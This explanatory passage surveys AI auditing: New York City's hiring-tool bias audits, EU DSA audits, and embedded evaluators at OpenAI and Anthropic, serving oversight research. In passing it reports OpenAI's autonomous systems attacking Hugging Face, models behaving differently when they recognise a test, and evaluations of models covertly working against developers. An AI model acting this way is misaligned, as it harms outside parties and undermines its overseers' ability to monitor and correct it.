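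Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits were missing data on the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing data outnumbered those included. When an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the researchers could calculate a range of possible values for each impact ratio. In the most extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others. Both percentages show how many results are uncertain and do not measure how many tools discriminate.

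Employers can't fill in missing data on applicants' race or sex by guessing from their names, because the city does not accept inferred data in a bias audit.

### Pooled data from several employers

Several employers can rely on one audit of their combined data, as long as each has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Combining the data can hide a gap at one employer or create one that none of them has. The figures below are invented.

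| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A hidden gap** | | | |
| Employer A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Other employers | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Combined | 960 of 2,000 (48%) | 930 of 2,000 (46.5%) | 0.97 |
| **A false gap** | | | |
| Warehouse company | 540 of 900 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Law firm | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 1.00 |
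| Combined | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 0.43 |

The city lets employers pool their data even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs. An employer that selects women at half the rate of men can therefore publish a pooled ratio of 0.97 for women's selection rate to men's. Pooling can also show a disparity that neither employer has. If a warehouse company and a law firm each select men and women at the same rate, their combined ratio can be 0.43 when most of the women applied to the one that rejects most applicants.

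Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may be because the audits pooled data from several employers, which is legal, but an applicant to JetBlue can't learn from such a report how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

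The scoring rate can mislead too, because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

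In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 13 reports, found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This seems much more favourable, but it is a share of ratios, not of audits with at least one low ratio. If 2.3% of ratios are low and each audit contains 23 ratios, as the city's résumé example does, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio by chance alone (1 − (377/386)²³, if the ratios are independent).

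The quality of the audits varied widely. An auditor may use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and the city sets no requirements for creating that data. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group in the long run, so such an audit reveals nothing about the tool.

In 54% of the audits, a basic calculation error produced an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition. The auditor had generally divided by a rate other than the highest.

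Some companies replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made year-to-year changes hard to follow. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, a standard format that software can read, and a duty to keep old audits online.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

For Wright and colleagues' study, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The rate for audit reports was also 5% among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for shops, warehouses or restaurants.

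It is tempting to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law. But an employer without a published report may:

- not use an automated tool at all;
- use one but give its output too little weight for the law to apply;
- have posted the report where the students didn't find it;
- be unaware of the law, or still be looking for an auditor;
- have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it.

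The first three can be lawful. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer had to publish one. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. If 20 did, the 18 reports would mean that 90% of them had complied, but if 300 did, the rate would be only 6%.

The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law.

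Interviews with auditors suggest that some employers withhold reports. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in that study said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

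Employers have a reason to hold back a bad result. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing may be much smaller than the cost of losing that lawsuit.

If employers withhold bad results, published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors test 100 tools and 40 have a low impact ratio. If employers publish 80% of the good results and 25% of the bad ones, the public will see 48 good reports and 10 bad ones. About 17% of published reports will show a low ratio, compared with 40% of all audits.

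Groves and colleagues blame the law's design for much of this. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data, partly because the employer has to arrange the audit while the vendor often holds the records. The study is limited because some auditors declined to take part and some of the researchers had helped write civil society groups' comments on the draft rules.

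### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools.

Two complaints in two years is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because the complaint system often failed when the Comptroller's staff tested it. They phoned the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local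 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so neither check could catch an employer that had published nothing.

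The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Its commissioner at the time had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the law.

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect it too.

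The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

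Connecticut has drawn on the New York law but left out its central requirement. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), employers there must tell applicants and employees about automated tools from October 2027 but don't have to commission bias audits. Courts may consider an employer's own bias testing in a discrimination case.

### Yearly audits under the DSA

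Article 37 of the DSA gives auditors a much broader task. Every very large platform or search engine must pay for an audit of itself at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The company chooses the auditor but must give it access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. This access can include documentation that outside researchers rarely get.

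The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the conclusions on individual duties are more informative. If the auditor couldn't examine something, they must explain why in the report.

A company that receives anything other than a positive opinion has one month to write an "audit implementation report" explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. The company sends both reports to the regulators and must publish them within three months of receiving the audit, but it can remove confidential information.

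Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that verification would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy. In an audit published in late 2026, FTI Consulting, the auditor Pornhub pays, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

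FTI had to judge whether Pornhub's reasons were good enough under the law. It did not need to discover hidden facts, because Pornhub had openly stated its policy. The rating does not measure how many children use the site.

### Disinformation and recommendation systems

The DSA audits provide less direct evidence on disinformation than their broad scope suggests. The reports assess companies' performance against the risks set out in the Act, but Scott and Jahangir note that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

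The Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest must also offer a version that isn't based on profiling the user. An auditor can confirm both by reading the terms of service and testing the settings. TikTok could pass those checks even if its feed favoured one party's videos, as Ibrahim and colleagues found it did in the United States. To detect such a skew, the auditor would have to treat it as a systemic risk and test for it.

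Companies can also sign a voluntary code on disinformation, and since July 2025 the yearly audits have covered the commitments they make under it. Auditors can check only the commitments a company has signed, and X left the code in 2023. X still has to assess and reduce the risks that disinformation poses to elections, but that duty is much vaguer than the commitments in the code.

An auditor could add information that is missing from the figures in companies' own risk assessments. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this covered all the AI-generated videos on the platform.

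An auditor with access to TikTok's records could have people check a random sample of unlabelled videos. If 2% of the sample turned out to be AI-generated and the platform had a billion unlabelled videos, TikTok would have missed about 20 million. The 75.7 million videos it labelled would then be roughly 79% of all AI-generated videos (75.7 ÷ 95.7). Readers can't tell from the reported total alone whether the true share is 79% or 10%.

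### How auditors choose samples

No auditor can read every post or moderation decision on a large platform, so an audit's conclusions depend on which ones the auditor samples. The EU's detailed rules for DSA audits require the auditor to choose a sample that minimises the risk of missing a breach, without interference from the company. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, argue that the law leaves too much open, including how to measure harm to fundamental rights and which rights to prioritise. Without shared standards, two auditors could examine the same platform in very different ways.

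Sekwenz and colleagues stress that a sample must be adequate for the particular risk and for the people it affects. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 moderation decisions at random, and 2% of the platform's decisions concern posts in Romanian. Moderators get 30% of the Romanian decisions wrong and 3% of the others. The overall error rate is then about 3.5%:

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 3% ≈ 3.5%

If the auditor had decided beforehand that an error rate below 5% was acceptable, the platform would pass. Her sample would include only about 20 Romanian decisions, so she could estimate their error rate only to within about 20 percentage points. To estimate it to within 5 points, she would need about 320 Romanian decisions, which she would have to sample separately.

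Under the EU rules, the 5% limit in this example is a "materiality threshold", the point at which errors are serious enough to affect the auditor's conclusion. Sekwenz and colleagues propose separate thresholds for each kind of risk and, where relevant, for vulnerable groups of users. A platform that failed Romanian speakers could then no longer pass by treating everyone else well.

This would make audits more expensive, and Sekwenz and colleagues already describe them as resource-intensive and hard to scale. They propose a decision tree that guides auditors through each part of a platform, the people it affects and the rights at stake. They developed the tree in workshops of 4, 11 and 20 experts, using fictional users, so they have not shown that it would find problems current audits miss.

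### When the audited company pays

Both laws try to make auditors independent, but both allow the company under examination to choose and pay them.

| | New York City's hiring law | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who arranges the audit | The employer, or often the vendor | The platform |
| Main conflicts of interest the law bars | Helping to build, sell or use the tool; working for the employer or vendor; having a financial interest in either | Selling the platform related services in the year before or after the audit; fees that depend on the result |
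| Limit on repeat work | None | Ten consecutive years |
| Official approval of auditors | None | None, but the law requires proven expertise |

An auditor who satisfies all these rules may still hope for next year's contract, and she can please the client without falsifying anything. Under the New York law, for example, she could choose which years of data to use, whether to pool it with other employers' data, and whether to leave out a small group.

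The clearest evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. Wright and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the economist Esther Duflo and others, who ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully.

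The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of payment from that of rechecking. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than an AI audit, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while a second AI auditor would need the same data and an agreed method.

FTI's repeated criticism of Pornhub shows that a paid auditor can reach an unwelcome conclusion. But one case doesn't show how often auditors soften their findings, and this is hard to tell from published reports because a softened report looks much like an honest favourable one. A regulator could find out by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of audits.

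### HireVue and "audit-washing"

Critics use the term "audit-washing" when a company uses an audit to look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. The best-known example involves HireVue, which sells software for video interviews and job applicant assessments. HireVue hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and announced in January 2021 that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

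The audit examined one use of HireVue's software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued that the audit did not support such a broad claim. It did not cover facial analysis or predictions of employees' performance, the uses critics had attacked. At about the same time, HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis.

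Engler criticizes HireVue's publicity more than the quality of the audit. A narrow audit can be useful if readers know what it covered, but an employer who read only the announcement could easily have thought the auditor had cleared all of HireVue's assessments.

Gerchick and colleagues found similar claims in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

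Supporters of auditing reply that accreditation, standards and legal liability can limit such abuse. Each would address a different weakness:

- An accrediting body could refuse or withdraw approval from auditors who do poor work. New York City has no list of approved auditors from which to remove them.
- Standards could ban randomly generated scores and require auditors to show how missing data might change each ratio.
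- Liability would let people who relied on a negligent audit sue the auditor, who would then have more to lose than a client.

None of these would automatically have prevented HireVue's announcement, because the company wrote it. A regulator could treat an exaggerated claim about an audit as deceptive advertising. Auditors could also insist on contracts that let them correct a client publicly, but a client could avoid this by hiring an auditor who doesn't insist.

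Financial auditors already have all three safeguards, yet they approved Enron's and Wirecard's accounts for years before the companies collapsed. Liability could also lead to more audits as narrow as HireVue's, because an auditor who fears a lawsuit may agree to check only what she can easily prove.

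## Audits conducted inside AI companies

AI companies have usually given outside testers a nearly finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before the public does, and some of the worst failures could happen then. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by querying the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research does the embedded work it recommends, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about procedures is hard to dispute.

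In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to admit embedded evaluators, on terms that vary a great deal.

### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated OpenAI in August 2026 after the company's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three METR researchers had six days to answer seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact their report. A fixed list of questions keeps a short investigation manageable, but it limits what investigators look for, and they may lack the time or permission to pursue other problems they notice.

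METR began its work with Anthropic in 2025 by reading redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risks of its models, asking for further evidence, and commenting on the redactions. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it also used evidence from an earlier review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For that earlier review, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of the report it was reviewing, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

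In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that black-box testing could not have revealed.

METR later worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

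On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. It can require some redactions.

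Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

### What Anthropic redacted

Even without a veto, a company can remove much of the evidence from an audit report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first long assessment, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

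METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, which is much better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This matters more than usual because METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and another expert might have read it differently.

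The assessment also let an outsider compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

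The public sentence sounded more certain than the private one, though it was not false. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said the company's models might already have crossed that threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

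OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

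| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards | Saved versions of the model and records from that run |
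| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | The models' internals |

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work, and it is closer to that than to an audit for the public.

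Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff, such as a claim that a team skipped a safety test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

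Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December for its audit at OpenAI and accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model deceived its users, its public report would leave that out. The full report would still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers could not keep the finding to themselves.

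Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint about her managers might well stay silent.

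OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In early December, researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on access could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The pilot is still running, so nobody can yet tell how much the limits will matter.

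### Four levels of assurance

Readers told that an outsider "audited" a company can't tell whether the auditor spent a week reading documents or a year checking them. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each report with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence it deserves.

| Level | Evidence | Claim it can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides, with some independent testing | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for all leading developers |
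| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | The company manages its main risks adequately, beyond any one system | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Independent checks across the company's systems and processes, with few assumptions left | The same, with much more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to expose a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

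Suppose a company claims that only 20 employees can copy its most advanced model. At the first level, an auditor might read the access policy and ask the security team whether the company follows it. At the second, she could inspect the access logs and interview people outside that team. At the fourth, she would also need evidence beyond the company's own logs that nobody had altered them and that the company had no second, unlogged copy of the model.

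An audit with long, deep access doesn't automatically qualify for a high assurance level. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but mostly on one question, whereas AAL-2 requires a view of the company's risks as a whole. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. In the example, the finding about the 20 employees might lapse when the company moves the model to a new data centre.

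### Why companies limit access

Anthropic said it made its redactions to protect trade secrets. A competitor that learned how the company divides its computing power between experiments could save months of trial and error. Access to records of real conversations also raises privacy concerns, because they can contain medical details or confidential business plans. Giving an auditor a copy of a model, or a list of ways around its safeguards, creates a security risk because the auditor becomes a target for thieves.

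Auditors can themselves be targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public AI models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

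Trade secrecy and security justify some limits on auditors' access better than others. Trade secrecy is a good reason to keep a training method out of a public report, but a weaker reason to hide it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Companies also have good security reasons to stop auditors from taking a model off the premises, but these don't justify preventing them from questioning engineers in the company's office.

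Secure on-site review solves much of the security problem, because the auditor works in the company's building on the company's computers and the material never leaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive items, under a stricter agreement. The drawback is that the company controls the equipment and may be able to watch what the auditor looks for.

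With structured access, an auditor can run approved analyses without receiving the underlying material. For example, she could send the company a program that counts how many conversations mention a certain drug, and get back the total without reading any of them. Brundage and colleagues also propose having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Someone would then have to check that the summaries were accurate and that the company had not influenced them.

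### Proving which model the auditor tested

A company could still run the auditor's tests on a safer model than the one it sells. Cryptographic methods can detect this without revealing the model.

Suppose a tiny hiring model multiplies an applicant's years of experience by one secret weight and her test result by another, then adds the two. The weights are 2 and 3. An applicant with four years of experience and a test result of 5 gets a score of 23:

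2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23

The audit would go like this:

1. The company uses the weights and a secret random number to calculate a short code, called a commitment, and gives the code to the auditor. She can't work out the weights from it, and the company can't find other weights that would fit the same code.
2. The auditor sends the applicant's details, 4 and 5.
3. The company returns the score of 23 with a "zero-knowledge proof". This is a file showing that the weights behind the commitment produce 23 from those inputs, without revealing the weights.
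4. The auditor's software checks the file against the commitment.

If the company secretly switched to weights of 1 and 4, the score would be 24, and the company could not produce a valid proof for that score. The proof reveals only that the score is correct, but the scores themselves can reveal a lot. In a model this small, a second applicant's score would usually let the auditor calculate both weights, though this is far harder in a model with billions of weights.

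The main obstacle is the time the proofs take. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, whereas the run itself takes seconds at most. An auditor who wanted to measure a hiring gap to within 3 percentage points would need 3,350 test cases by the earlier calculation. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take one machine about five weeks. Better methods and more machines would shorten this, but the leading models are much larger, which would lengthen it.

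The proof also covers only the model behind the commitment. To show that the public uses the same model, the company would have to provide proofs for some ordinary users' answers too. Filters and search tools outside the model would need separate proofs. A valid proof does not show whether the auditor chose good tests or where the training data came from.

Secure hardware is an alternative that needs less computation. Some chips can sign a record of exactly which program they ran, with little loss of speed. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such protections.

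### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement that commits each company to an outside audit. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the agreement's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but most people call it the White House Accord.

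*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company that signed the accord promised to introduce "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls were working. A committee of the company's board would review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The text leaves open the possibility that the steps could become legislation.

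The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

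A company therefore has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The audit itself has no deadline. The list also doesn't specify what qualifications the auditor needs, what the company must let the auditor see, or whether anyone has to publish the results.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a requirement for accreditation, but she is right that there is a gap in the oversight of auditors. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he thinks this is plausibly correct. If so, a company can comply by running a few narrow pilot projects whose scope it helped to set. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body for AI auditors, modelled on the one that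 inspects US financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

### What the same access could reveal about other harms

These arrangements mainly concern safety and security. None of the METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assignments described above was designed to look for unfair bias, copied work or false news. Transluce's comes closest because it covers deception and manipulation by models, but its subject is the quality of OpenAI's tests rather than what voters read. Outsiders who want inside evidence on these three harms have mostly had to rely on courts, the DSA or a cooperative institution such as Centennial College.

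To study bias, auditors would benefit most from additional access to saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Gao and colleagues suspected that developers' attempts to correct older biases had made newer models favour Black applicants, but they could test only finished models. An embedded auditor could send the same 24,024 pairs of résumés to the model before and after the training stage meant to correct bias. If the preference appeared only afterwards, that stage probably caused it. The auditor could also find out whether the company had already measured the preference. She still couldn't tell how the model affected real hiring, because employers hold those records.

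To investigate copyright, an auditor could search the training data for a particular book and trace where the company got it. She could also test GPT-4.1 without its safeguards to learn whether it had stored the later chapters of *Harry Potter* or was only refusing to reproduce them. But under terms like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company could treat the contents of its training data as confidential and remove the titles from her report. It would have a strong motive to do so, or to refuse the audit, because authors could use the findings in a lawsuit.

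For disinformation, the auditor could replace invented questions with a random sample of real ones, so companies could no longer object that her questions were unrepresentative. If she drew 10,000 conversations about how to vote, with names removed, and found errors in 300, the error rate would be 3%, with a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. She could use search logs to see how often a chatbot had relied on the Pravda network, even when it didn't cite the sites. She might also find a group of users mass-producing propaganda in the company's account records, although only the social media platforms could show how many people saw it.

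## Before-and-after evidence: whether companies change

A company that improves its product after a bad audit may have been about to improve it anyway. To find out whether the audit made the difference, a researcher needs a measurement from before the audit, the same measurement afterwards, and both measurements for similar companies that nobody audited. The estimate is then

effect of the audit = improvement at audited companies − improvement at the others

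If the error rate falls by 18 points at an audited company and by 10 points at its unaudited rivals, the estimated effect of the audit is 8 points. This estimate could be wrong, because the audited company may also have faced a lawsuit, a new law or an unhappy customer that its rivals did not.

### Gender Shades and the retest

The best-known attempt at a before-and-after comparison began with *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Existing collections of test photographs could hide errors, because some were more than three-quarters male and almost entirely light-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Women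 made up 44.6% of the collection and darker-skinned people 46.4%.

The auditors had only black-box access, the same as any developer who used the products. They borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw warn the company before they tell the public:

1. In May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++.
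2. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies their paper, with the company names removed.
3. In February 2018 they published the results with the names restored. The New York Times covered the study, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside the original ones.

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the photographs through the three products again. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women, the group for whom all five products did worst in the retest:

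| Product | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |

The falls are far too large to be sampling error, even though the benchmark has only about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women. The products' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies didn't achieve these improvements by making the products worse for other people.

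### Whether Gender Shades caused the improvement

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody tested them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 49% then, it would have improved as much as IBM's did, without an audit. If it had been 31% all along, all of IBM's improvement could be due to the audit. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how fast Amazon and Kairos were improving. They point out that the two companies in 2018 looked more like the audited companies before the audit than after it, which suggests the audit may have had an effect.

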